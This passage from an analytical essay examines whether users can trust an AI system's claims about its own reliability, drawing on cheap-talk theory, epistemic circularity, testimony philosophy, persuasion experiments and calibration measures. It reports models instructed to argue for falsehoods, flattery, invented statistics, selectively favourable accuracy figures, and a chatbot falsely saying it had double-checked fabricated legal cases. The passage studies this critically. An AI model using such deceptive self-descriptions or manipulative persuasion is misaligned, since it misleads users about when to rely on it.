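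A vaguer message can still be credible. If the developer says only "below 30" or "above 30", the user's best estimate is 15 in the first case and 65 in the second. A developer whose system is right exactly 30 percent of the time would like the user to rely on it as if it were right 40 percent of the time. That is 25 points from either estimate, so the developer has no reason to prefer one message. A developer with a worse system prefers the low estimate, because 65 is too far above what it wants, and one with a better system prefers the high estimate, so neither gains by lying. But if the developer wants 25 or more points of extra reliance, even the vaguer message isn't credible, and the user should ignore whatever the developer says.

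MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* describe two extremes. If both sides want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver learns nothing useful from the message. AI developers fall somewhere in between, since they profit when their answers are useful but also when people simply use their systems. A user can't find out exactly where a particular developer falls by asking, because a developer could say "we only want what is good for you" whether or not it was true.

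A source's word about itself is evidence when the source can withhold facts but can't misstate them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who both published in 1981, with starting the study of such cases. Their central idea is that silence counts against the sender. Suppose five developers have had their systems tested, with scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and each can publish its score or keep quiet. If all keep quiet, a user's best guess about any of them is the average, 70, so the developers with 90 and 80 do better by publishing. The remaining three average 60, so the one with 70 publishes as well. The last two average 55, so the one with 60 also publishes. Only the developer with 50 stays silent, and everyone can infer its score.

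For this to work, users must know that the scores exist. Suppose five more developers never ran the test, and that their systems would also have averaged 70. A silent developer may now have no score to publish, so the developers with 60 and 50 can stay silent and pass as untested. A user's best guess about a silent system is then about 66, which is higher than either of their scores. Reply C, which quoted accuracy on medical questions in general and left out the lower figure for combining medicines, exploits this kind of ignorance. The woman doesn't know that anyone has measured the lower figure, so she has no reason to notice that it's missing.

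The user must also be able to check the facts in practice. ChatGPT invented legal precedents for Schwartz, and a model can invent a test score just as easily. Until the user opens the link and finds the test, a precise figure is no better evidence of reliability than an unsupported assurance.

Both theories also assume that the sender knows the truth and chooses its message for the effect it will have. That may describe the developer, but the developer isn't in the conversation. The model may have no reliable estimate of its accuracy on the question at hand, and it may leave out a test result only because nobody asked. So not every omission in a chat is evidence of an unfavorable result. Omissions from what a company publishes are better evidence, because someone there decided what to leave out.

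*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these two kinds of case as ends of a continuum. Between them, a speaker can lie but faces some penalty for it. A company that publishes a false test score risks its reputation, so its published figures are more credible than the same figures in a chat window, though not beyond doubt.

### A gauge that vouches for itself

A user who has no outside evidence may be tempted to test the system against itself. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who does this with her fuel gauge. In the version Barnett (2013) gives in *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?*, Roxanne doesn't know whether the gauge works and has no other way to tell how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads a quarter, and she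 reasons the same way. After ten days the gauge has a perfect record by her count, and she concludes that it is reliable.

Her record is no evidence that the gauge is reliable, even if the gauge is excellent. The readings agree with her beliefs about the tank because she got those beliefs from the readings, and they would have agreed equally well if the needle had been stuck, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Schwartz made much the same mistake if he took the excerpts that ChatGPT wrote for him as support for the citations it had already given him.

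The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines an epistemically circular argument as one that defends a source's reliability with premises that come from that source. The shortest such argument takes the source's word that it is reliable. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

Barnett's version takes place on an island of knights, who answer every question correctly, knaves, who answer every question incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. A visitor, Raymond, asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and the stranger says yes. Suppose Raymond thought the three types equally likely before he asked. Knights and knaves always say yes to this question, and fools say yes half the time, so the chance that the stranger is a knight rises from 33 to 40 percent. The chance that he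 is a knave rises by the same amount, so the chance that he will answer the next question correctly stays at 50 percent. Raymond would have learned far more from a no, since only a fool could give that answer.

Stewart Cohen, who named the problem of easy knowledge, argued that if people may believe a source before establishing its reliability, they can learn that it is reliable far too easily, as Roxanne does. Requiring them to establish its reliability first seems natural, but the requirement is hard to meet. Nobody can check eyesight without eventually looking at something, or memory without remembering earlier checks. If each source's reliability must be established by another source, we run out of sources, and James Van Cleve has defended some circular support on the ground that the alternative is scepticism about everything.

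Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) gives the best-known defence of using a source to support its own reliability. Suppose someone checks a large sample of beliefs formed by looking and listening, and finds that 97 percent are true. Checking them also required perception, but Alston argues that the result can still justify trust in perception. If it is reasonable to believe what we see unless we have a strong reason not to, then each individual finding is reasonable before we have any view about perception in general, and together the findings can support such a view.

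Alston admits that such an argument can't rationally persuade someone who really doubts the source, because that person will also doubt the premises. In later work, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Alston added that a crystal-ball gazer could construct the same argument, so it doesn't help anyone tell good sources from bad ones. Lynch and Silva (2016) argue that accepting circular support has even greater drawbacks than Alston thought.

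Alston's argument can't convince a user who questions a model's answer. The main excuse for circularity doesn't apply either. We accept circularity for eyesight and memory because we have no independent way to check them, but Roxanne could fill the tank and see what the gauge reads, and the woman can read the leaflet.

Many philosophers hold that Roxanne may believe the gauge's readings about the fuel but may not conclude from them that the gauge is reliable. Barnett thinks this position is unstable. If she may believe that the tank is full, and she can see that the gauge reads "full", it follows that the gauge is right today. After ten such days it has a flawless record, which is normally good evidence of reliability. Since it is hard to find a faulty step in this reasoning, Barnett rejects the starting assumption that Roxanne may trust an unvetted gauge about the fuel. On this view, a source's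 word about itself is not a special case. If the woman has no reason to believe the model's claim that it is reliable, she has no reason to believe its unsupported claims about her medicines either.

Some ways of using a source to test itself seem sound. Steup (2013), in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, calls it dogmatic to trust a witness only because he says he is reliable, but sees nothing wrong with critically using a rich body of his testimony to judge his reliability. A long account gives an unreliable witness many chances to contradict himself.

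Users can test whether a model is guessing by asking it the same question in several new conversations. A model guessing between yes and no will give the same answer five times in a row only about 6 percent of the time, so five matching answers are good evidence that it isn't guessing. They don't show whether it has learned the wrong answer, because a model that has will repeat it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly points out that if our eyes misled us at random, we would notice the inconsistencies, but we could miss a systematic error.

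### Giving one's word

So far we have treated a speaker's words like a gauge reading. Defenders of the assurance view of testimony think this misses what happens when one person tells another something. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran argues that a statement is a reason to believe because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Exchange of Words*, a review of Moran's later book, uses beer to illustrate the difference. If you see me walk to the fridge, you have evidence that it contains beer. If I tell you it does, I also give you a right to complain if it doesn't. Moran adds that we normally distrust evidence, such as a footprint or a cigarette butt, if someone planted it for us to find. Statements are always planted in this sense, yet we believe them, so Moran concludes that they aren't ordinary evidence.

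*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) describes telling someone something as inviting them to trust you. If I tell you that it's noon and you give my word no weight, I may fairly feel slighted, unless your doubt is about my watch. If you merely overheard me telling someone else, you haven't turned down an invitation. By telling you, I also become answerable to you. You can ask for a reason, and if I have none, I have misled you.

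A speaker can also decline to give this kind of backing. Hinchman imagines someone who corrects a friend about the history of the Liar Paradox, then adds "don't take my word for it" and refers the friend to an ancient book. The speaker still asserts the correction but no longer asks for trust. Reply A, the link to the leaflet, works the same way. The woman doesn't have to rely on the model's word, so we don't need to settle whether a model can give its word.

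"I am reliable" is a strange thing for a model to say on the assurance view. A user who doubts the model has already refused to take its word, and would have to take its word to believe this statement. Hinchman notes that if a hearer's right to believe a speaker depended on thinking the speaker reliable, the hearer couldn't base that opinion on the speaker's testimony without circular reasoning. Hinchman avoids this problem by holding that the hearer needs only to trust the speaker, without any opinion about reliability, but the doubting user doesn't trust the model.

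The review doubts that assurance and evidence are opposed. Planted evidence needn't mislead, since people also leave evidence to help us. And assurances seem to work partly because speakers face consequences for breaking them. A hearer can reason that the speaker wouldn't have invited complaints without good grounds. Bystanders can reason the same way, much as the threat of a speeding fine gives every driver, not only the police, a reason to expect others to keep to the limit.

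If that is right, responsibility affects the likelihood ratio. Suppose a real penalty for false assurances cut the share of unreliable systems that gave them from 90 to 30 percent, while 95 percent of reliable systems still vouched for themselves. Of the 100 systems, 57 reliable and 12 unreliable ones would then do so, and the woman's estimate would rise from 0.60 to 0.83. The same assurance would be better evidence because fewer unreliable systems would give it.

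### Whether a model can answer for what it says

When the cases ChatGPT supplied turned out to be fake, the judge could fine Schwartz, his colleague and their firm, but there was nothing useful he could have done to ChatGPT.

According to Moran, quoted in Lawlor's *Telling as Joint Action* (2019), a speaker must take responsibility freely, and responsibility "only makes sense as consciously assumed". A speaker can do this without planning, so Moran includes remarks that people blurt out, but not words caused by electrical stimulation of the brain. Whether a model's output is more like a blurted remark or like those words depends on whether the model in any sense understands what it is doing, and philosophers disagree about that.

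Lawlor would relax the standard. Someone who blurts out a remark may learn what she has said only by hearing it, and small children do things together with adults before they can form complicated intentions. If telling is a joint activity that needs only shared goals and expectations, a model might be able to take part. It would still be unclear what it would mean to hold the model to its word.

Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, take the stricter view that making a claim is an action and that only a moral agent can give reasons in conversation. In their view, if a machine can't be responsible for what it does, it can't be responsible for what it says either. *AI assertion* proposes a more practical condition: a system can assert something only if those it deals with can sanction it.

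Users have something like a sanction, because they can mark a reply as bad and the developer may train later versions on those marks. It is doubtful whether this penalises anyone. But if graders can spot false assurances, training will make them rarer in unreliable systems, which would raise the likelihood ratio as a fine would. Training could therefore supply the evidential benefit of responsibility without Moran's conscious undertaking. It could also make assurances weaker evidence, if graders can't tell true ones from false ones and simply like being reassured.

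*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues against holding the developer responsible and treating the model as only speaking on its behalf, because a speaker owes this kind of responsibility to a particular hearer. It concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility. The objection is persuasive for single answers, since a developer that never saw the reply about the woman's medicines hasn't given her its word about them. It is less persuasive for general claims, because a company can tell its customers how often its system is right on a given kind of question and promise to compensate them if the figure is false.

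*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) offers a reason to be wary of replies that merely sound responsible. Models learn from text in which people vouched for things, but this doesn't give the models those people's standing. The paper predicts that training will preserve the general features of such talk more consistently than the details of who said something, where it came from and what reasons there were to doubt it. ChatGPT's use of "upon double-checking" when it hadn't checked anything fits this prediction well.

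A source, including a model, can be worth consulting even if it cannot give its word. The review of Moran points out that young children rarely if ever give assurances in Moran's sense, yet they tell us where their toys are. But when a source cannot give its word, a user has reason to believe its statements only as far as they are good evidence, and can hold nobody responsible if they turn out to be false.

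### What gives a self-description force

Suppose the model tells the woman, "An outside laboratory tested this version of me on 500 questions about combining medicines, and I got 90 percent right. Here is the test." This is also a source's word about itself, but it is better evidence than "I am reliable."

She can check the statement without trusting the model, by opening the link to see whether it leads to the laboratory's report. Even if she never opens it, the statement is a little safer to rely on than an assurance without a link, provided that other people do open it and that a false report would cause trouble for the developer.

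The statement would also have been different if the system were worse. A model that got 60 percent right would have to quote 60, quote nothing, or quote a figure that the report contradicts. "I was trained on medical textbooks" may be true and easy to confirm, but it won't help her tell good systems from bad ones if both were trained on such textbooks. Other evidence is harder to check. If a model's expressions of doubt closely matched its mistakes, they would be useful evidence, but a user would need a long record of its answers to discover that.

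A laboratory that publishes a test result under its own name is accountable for it and would suffer if it had made the figure up. This matters most when a user can't check the result herself, for example because the test questions are kept secret to stop developers from training on them. She then has to rely on the laboratory's word, and to ask who paid for the test and whether the laboratory has been right before. These are ordinary questions about a human institution, and she can look for the answers in other sources, which she can't do with the model's opinion of itself.

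## How strongly AI persuades, and whether trust follows accuracy

The woman with the two medicines could open the laboratory's report, but many users decide as soon as they read a reply. Researchers study such decisions by having a model argue for an answer and counting how many people adopt it. A skilled teacher and a skilled liar would both get a high count, so the count doesn't show whether the influence was good for those people.

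A more useful measure compares how often people follow the system when it is right with how often they follow it when it is wrong. The difference between the two rates is the influence's sensitivity to truth. Suppose again that a user doubts 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 wrong. If a reassuring manner leads the user to follow 80 percent of each group, it has no sensitivity to truth. If a reply leads the user to follow 80 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones, the user rejects 14 right answers (underuse) and follows only 9 wrong ones (overreliance).

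When users' trust is not very sensitive to accuracy, their agreement is poor evidence that an answer is right. This doesn't prove manipulation, because someone who knows no physics may find a sound argument and an unsound one equally convincing even if the speaker is completely honest.

### Learning from an adviser's record

People can tell right answers from wrong ones by judging the argument or by remembering how often the adviser has been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were. One question asked which way a helium balloon in a car moves when the car speeds up (forwards). The researchers had chosen questions that fool people, and participants got about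 half right, no better than guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one argued for each half the time. On the fifth question every adviser argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched.

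The first experiment had 123 participants, who saw the correct answer after each conversation. The second had 128, who did not see it. In both, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 participants to see the correct answers or not. Its fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer on that question, however good its record. About half of these participants talked to the adviser, and the rest saw only a one-line hint. The table gives the results for conversations.

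| Fifth question | Feedback | Switched, helpful adviser | Switched, mixed adviser | Switched, unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Participant sure and right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Participants followed the helpful adviser much more than the unhelpful one when they received feedback, but without feedback the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The unhelpful adviser did somewhat better in the last row, 48 percent against 38, but a gap of that size could easily be chance.

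Jacovi and colleagues proposed a nearly identical test for warranted trust, in which researchers make a system better or worse and see whether people's trust changes. Participants' trust changed accordingly only when they had feedback.

The participants in the 67 percent all gave up a correct answer because an adviser that had been right four times out of four told them to. Deferring to an adviser with a perfect record still made sense, because across the experiments, 45 percent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. Their trust followed the adviser's accuracy up to that point.

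The study's design partly explains the result without feedback. In the first four questions, each adviser agreed with two of the participant's firm beliefs and disagreed with the other two. The helpful adviser disagreed where the participant was confidently wrong, and the unhelpful one where the participant was confidently right. Without seeing the correct answers, a participant had no way to tell these two patterns apart. Outside the laboratory, people's firm beliefs are probably right more often than this, so people would notice sooner that an adviser who disputes them is unhelpful.

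In the third experiment, participants without feedback accepted the adviser's answer in 81 percent of the early conversations where it was right and 48 percent of those where it was wrong, so they resisted many of the bad arguments. But people who had resisted the unhelpful adviser were no more wary of it on the fifth question. They seem to have rejected its individual claims without concluding anything about the adviser.

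Even with feedback, the unhelpful adviser persuaded 61 percent of unsure participants. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. When an adviser has been wrong on four two-option questions in a row, the sensible response is to ignore it or even pick the other answer.

These participants knew that the adviser was bad. When asked how likely they would be to follow it in a real situation, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7. Yet they still relied on it. Users who sincerely say they distrust a persuasive system may still do what it suggests, so doubt does not necessarily protect them.

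Participants were also poor at working out why the adviser was wrong. Someone had instructed the unhelpful adviser to mislead them, but they thought errors were about as likely an explanation.

Jones and colleagues found that participants relied heavily on the adviser from the first conversation, and relied on it less only when feedback exposed mistakes. The researchers had expected participants to start out wary and to trust a good adviser more over time. A system that argues for its own reliability will often be talking to someone who already relies on it heavily, so it may have little underuse to correct.

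These percentages may not hold in everyday use. The participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university and earned nothing extra for right answers. All five conversations took place in one sitting, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards. Few real systems are instructed to argue for a falsehood. Users also rarely get feedback as clear as a screen that shows the correct answer. For example, someone who follows bad career advice may never find out that it was bad.

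### Models against human persuaders

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced some of the AI advisers with people. They recruited 386 adults online, of whom 263 made decisions and the rest gave advice. The AI adviser was now GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. Everyone who made decisions got feedback.

Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83 percent of the time and with the human advisers 65 percent of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83 percent of those talking to the model adopted its answer, compared with 50 percent of those talking to a person.

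A good record also helped the model more than it helped human advisers. On the last question, 90 percent of participants switched to the model's answer if it had always been right, and 55 percent did if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be chance. One likely reason is that the human advisers often didn't understand the answers they had to defend, and a person who gives the right answer for a silly reason earns less credit for it. Even when arguing for a true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the model.

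These people were amateurs, but *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was at least as good as expert debaters at changing people's political opinions.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid human persuaders for each success. Their first study had 1,242 participants, including 888 who took a ten-question quiz and earned money for right answers. Some took it alone, some while chatting with a human persuader, and some while chatting with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the answer the model argued for 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for the human persuaders.

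How persuasive the models are matters less here than what makes them persuasive. If they won mainly by explaining true answers well, their advantage would be good for users.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

In Liu and colleagues' study, quiz takers went along with the model 88.6 percent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7 percent when it argued for the wrong one. This gap overstates the truth's advantage in persuasion. People who took the quiz alone already got 70.2 percent right, so many of those who "followed" the truthful model would have given that answer anyway.

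A fairer comparison uses people's accuracy when answering alone as the baseline. Truthful persuasion by the model raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, to 82.4 percent, while deceptive persuasion lowered it by 15.1 points, to 55.1 percent. Deceptive persuasion therefore had a slightly larger effect.

This comparison also somewhat understates truthful persuasion, because there were fewer wrong answers to correct than right answers to change. Of every 100 answers that people would give alone, about 30 are wrong and 70 right. The truthful model corrected about 12 of the 30, or 41 percent, while the deceptive model turned about 15 of the 70 right answers wrong, or 22 percent. These are net figures, since some people may have moved the other way. They suggest that quiz takers who were wrong were roughly twice as easy to sway as those who were right. For human persuaders, the corresponding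 figures are 26 and 11 percent.

Jones and colleagues found a smaller advantage for the truth. They pooled the conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and its record didn't indicate whether it was right this time. Participants came to agree with the model 81 percent of the time when it argued for the truth and 71 percent when it argued for a falsehood.

That average combines very different results for confident and unsure participants. The truth had an advantage of about one percentage point among those who were 50 percent sure of their first answer, and about 17 points among those who were 90 percent sure. Nearly all of this difference came from people whose first answer was right. The surer they were, the harder it was to talk them out of it. People who were sure of a wrong answer were only a little harder to persuade than people who were unsure of one.

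Discussion also seems necessary for trust to follow accuracy. Participants who saw only the line "The correct answer is", followed by an option, were as likely to accept false hints as true ones. A conversation allows time for the flaws in a bad argument to emerge. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and the participant has to say when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9. When assigned to argue for day 5, the model gave up that position in 54 percent of conversations.

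Overall, the model gave up in 8 percent of the conversations where it had to defend a falsehood, and in only one of the 1,467 where it had to defend the truth. Without these conversations, the pooled advantage of the truth shrinks and just misses statistical significance, but the effect of confidence remains.

The two studies' results probably differ because their participants knew different amounts, and people can use what they know to reject a false argument. On their own, Liu and colleagues' quiz takers were right 70 percent of the time, while Jones and colleagues' participants were right about half the time. The quiz takers also earned money for right answers, which gave them a reason to think harder. Neither team varied knowledge or payment within one experiment, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

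Knowing more also helps people judge an adviser. Suppose an adviser is right half the time and a quiz taker is right 70 percent of the time. When they disagree, the adviser is wrong 70 percent of the time, so each disagreement is slight evidence against the adviser. If the quiz taker is right only half the time, a disagreement gives no evidence about which of them is wrong.

Liu and colleagues did find that people grew warier of the model. Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than the human persuaders, then lost about one point with each question. The decline came from the questions on which it argued for wrong answers. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80 percent confident of a right answer while the model argued against it. They followed the model 72.6 percent of the time before that experience and 60.5 percent afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference.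 This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people can learn to discount a model if they know enough to recognize when it is wrong.

In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, being persuaded by the model was only weak evidence that it was right. On the fifth question, it persuaded participants 78 percent of the time when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong. If the model is equally likely to be right or wrong, someone it persuades should think there is a 55 percent chance that its answer is right (78 / (78 + 63)). For human advisers, the rates were 65 and 33 percent, which gives a 66 percent chance. The experiment was too small to establish that the truth matters more when people do the persuading, but the direction is a little worrying, because as persuaders get better at making any case sound good, sounding good becomes weaker evidence that a case is right.

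In these experiments, models may also have argued better for the truth simply because it was usually the answer they would have given without being told what to say. If so, the truth's advantage would disappear whenever a model is sincerely wrong, which is when a doubting user most needs it. It is somewhat reassuring that the human advisers did just as well when they argued for the true answer to questions they had initially got wrong as to those they had got right.

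### Flattery, invented facts and confident wording

Jones and colleagues also analyzed what the persuaders said, using GPT-5.5 to sort all 3,563 conversations into categories that the researchers had developed and partly checked by hand. Flattery, such as telling participants how sharp they were, was associated with success. When the persuading model disagreed with a participant, flattery anywhere in the conversation was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of success, and flattery in the model's first message with about 2.5 times the odds.

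The result for first messages is more informative, because a compliment late in a conversation may only mean that the participant has already been persuaded. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random. A participant who opened with a friendly message may have been both more likely to receive a compliment and easier to persuade. The researchers controlled for some features of that message, including disagreement and length, but they say only random assignment could show that flattery caused the persuasion.

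If flattery does work, it probably works almost as well for wrong answers as for right ones, because telling someone they are clever is equally easy in both cases. Reply E has the same problem, since it complimented the woman on how carefully she thinks about her health.

Appeals to authority were associated with about half the odds of success. Models used these appeals more when they disagreed with the participant, so the appeals may partly be a sign of a difficult conversation. Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, avoided this problem by assigning the tactics at random.

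In the experiment, 602 people each read ten short messages written by a model, on subjects such as self-driving cars and laboratory-grown meat. Eight groups each saw a single deceptive tactic, a ninth saw three tactics combined, and a control group saw arguments that used only facts. Half the messages supported the reader's existing opinion and half opposed it. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7 before and after each message.

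When the message opposed the reader's opinion, two of the eight tactics changed opinions significantly more than honest arguments did. Inventing facts or selecting them misleadingly shifted readers in the intended direction 69.7 percent of the time, and keeping a claim vague while demanding that opponents prove it false did so 57.3 percent of the time. Fake expert endorsements did so 39.7 percent of the time, and the researchers don't report that these did better than honest arguments.

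On these subjects, some dishonest messages were more persuasive than honest ones. This is unsurprising, since a writer who can invent a statistic can choose an impressive one. Reply C is also effective because its selective figure, 98 percent, is impressive. Yeo and colleagues grouped selective facts with invented ones, so their result doesn't show how persuasive selective facts are on their own.

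Ten more people thought aloud while reading such messages. One, who opposed a ban on petrol cars, read an argument for the ban that contained made-up pollution figures. The reader doubted the figures but found the general story plausible, and moved from strong opposition to neutral. So doubting a number may not be enough to protect someone from the argument it supports. A user who suspects that "98 percent" is an exaggeration may still conclude that the model is very accurate.

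Readers who said they knew more about a subject resisted the deceptive messages better, as did those who scored well on a short test of whether people question their intuitive answers. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who enjoy thinking hard were also harder to persuade, but those who had studied more physics, logic or probability were not. Both studies suggest that a willingness to examine an argument helps. Their results differ on whether knowing the subject helps, perhaps because both teams relied on people's own reports of what they knew.

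Liu and colleagues looked for features of the models' language that might explain their success. Claude wrote about five times as many words as the human persuaders and used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". Conversations with more of these words also had higher rates of agreement, though a model can use them just as easily when its answer is wrong. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that the team tested in a second study, used them even more often but was less persuasive overall, so certainty can't be the whole explanation.

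### Counting attempts and counting successes

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) shows why the number of minds a model changes is a poor measure of how manipulative it is, even though flattery and invented facts can change minds. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

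They measured propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it. These correspond to El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between process harm and outcome harm.

Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two fictitious investment funds, or a choice between two fictitious food supplements. One group talked to a model instructed to use manipulative techniques to push them towards a particular view. Another talked to a model given only that goal and an instruction not to deceive. A third group talked to no model and instead turned over cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition or donating part of their bonus.

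To measure propensity, a second model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, pressure to conform and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent of replies from the model given only a goal and told not to deceive. So telling the model not to deceive was not enough to keep it from sometimes using these techniques unasked.

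The first model used manipulative techniques more than three times as often as the second, but it didn't do detectably better at changing opinions on policy or getting signatures. Both models beat the cards on these measures, but neither got significantly more donations than the cards did.

The results were mixed in the other two domains. The model instructed to manipulate was better at strengthening people's existing preferences between the funds, but no better at reversing them or at getting people to stake money. With the supplements, it reversed more preferences than the cards or the model given only a goal did. The model given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences about supplements.

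People were less likely to move towards the model's view when their conversations included appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when the conversations included attacks on other groups or attempts to make them doubt their surroundings. These correlations are weak, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. The result for guilt might also arise because models use it mainly when someone is already resisting.

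A test that looks only at effects therefore misses manipulation that fails. A model that tried to frighten the woman into taking her medicines would have treated her badly even if the attempt had failed. Such a test also counts honest persuasion as a danger. Reply A, the link to the official leaflet, changed her mind as completely as reply D, the lie about double-checking. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds for good reasons.

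Counting techniques has its own weakness, because it finds only those on the list. Neither the false claim to have double-checked nor the misleading accuracy figure fits any of the eight techniques well. Both are statements about the system itself, made in a calm and helpful tone. A model could give replies C and D repeatedly and still get a good score.

Sensitivity to truth avoids some of these problems, because a method scores well only if it changes minds more when the system is right. But researchers can measure it only on questions where they know the right answer, as Jones and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did, and not on questions such as whether to support a policy. The measure also can't show how the system persuaded someone in a single conversation, since a lie can support a true answer. Someone has to read what the system said and check whether it was accurate and relevant.

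### When the system argues for itself

In all these experiments, the model had to argue for something other than its own reliability, such as a quiz answer, a policy or a food supplement. Jones and colleagues came closest to testing a model that argues for itself. They instructed the model to build rapport and told it "you want them to trust you". But their list of tactics has no category for claims about the model's accuracy, so their results don't show how often it made such claims or whether they worked.

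Judging from the rest of the evidence, a bare claim such as "I am reliable" would probably have only a modest effect. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, 17 percent of participants gave up a correct answer after a one-line hint, and 42 percent did so after a conversation. The bare claim resembles the hint, and a fluent account of why the system is reliable would probably persuade more people, whether or not it was true.

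People would probably also find it hard to tell true claims of reliability from false ones. In these experiments, the truth had a clear advantage only among people who already felt sure of the right answer. Many people feel sure about some point of physics or logic, but few know how often a particular model is wrong about combining medicines. If the pattern holds, an unreliable system could persuade people that it is reliable about as successfully as a reliable one could.

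The participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments, however, had no particular reason to think that the adviser had a stake in which answer they chose. When a system praises itself, people may discount what it says because the system, or at least its developer, has an obvious interest in being believed. An experiment could test this by having accurate and inaccurate systems each argue for their own reliability to people who doubt them, and then measuring how well those people separate right answers from wrong ones.

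Finding out which of an adviser's earlier answers had been right clearly did help people judge it. This suggests that a list of the system's past answers, with the mistakes marked, would help a doubting user more than the system's claims about how careful it is. The list would have to come from someone other than the system, or at least be easy to check. It would also have to include questions like the user's, because a good record can mislead too. Two thirds of the participants who had seen the helpful adviser get everything right then let it talk them out of a correct answer.

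## Stating confidence and admitting limits

A list of a model's past answers, marked right or wrong, would show the woman with the two medicines how often it has been right. She would still want to know whether it is right this time. The model can state its confidence, such as "I am 90 percent sure", and what information it lacks. These statements sound more modest than "I am reliable", but they help her only if the model can judge its own answers and she understands what the statements mean.

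### Measuring calibration

One statement of confidence is nearly impossible to refute, because a model that was 90 percent sure and wrong may just have been unlucky. Researchers therefore collect many answers, group them by stated confidence and count how many in each group are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about combining medicines:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
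|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 20 points |

The model is well calibrated when it claims 90 percent confidence and overconfident when it claims 80 or 60 percent. Weighting each gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the answers gives (0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 10) + (0.2 × 20) = 7 points, which researchers call the expected calibration error. Anyone who has the table can correct for the overconfidence by reading "80 percent" as 70 and "60 percent" as 40.

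A low calibration error doesn't make a model's confidence useful. This model gets 74 of the 100 questions right, so it could give "74 percent" as its confidence every time and have no calibration error, but the woman would have no idea which answers to doubt. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones discrimination. Researchers measure it by comparing random pairs of one right and one wrong answer and counting how often the right one had the higher stated confidence, with a tie counting as half. A model that always gives "74 percent" scores 50 percent, the same as guessing. The model in the table scores about 75 percent, and published results for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 70 and 85 percent.

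The Brier score rewards both abilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. An answer given at 90 percent confidence adds 0.01 to the total before averaging if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes greatly worsen the score. On average, a model scores best by stating the probability it actually assigns to being right.

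### What models know about their own accuracy

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 percent, and their accuracy averaged 79 percent. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic problems from the American law school entrance test, and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. On a set that involved guessing the age at which a person would die, the models estimated a 34 percent chance of being within a year of the truth, when the real chance was about 10 percent.

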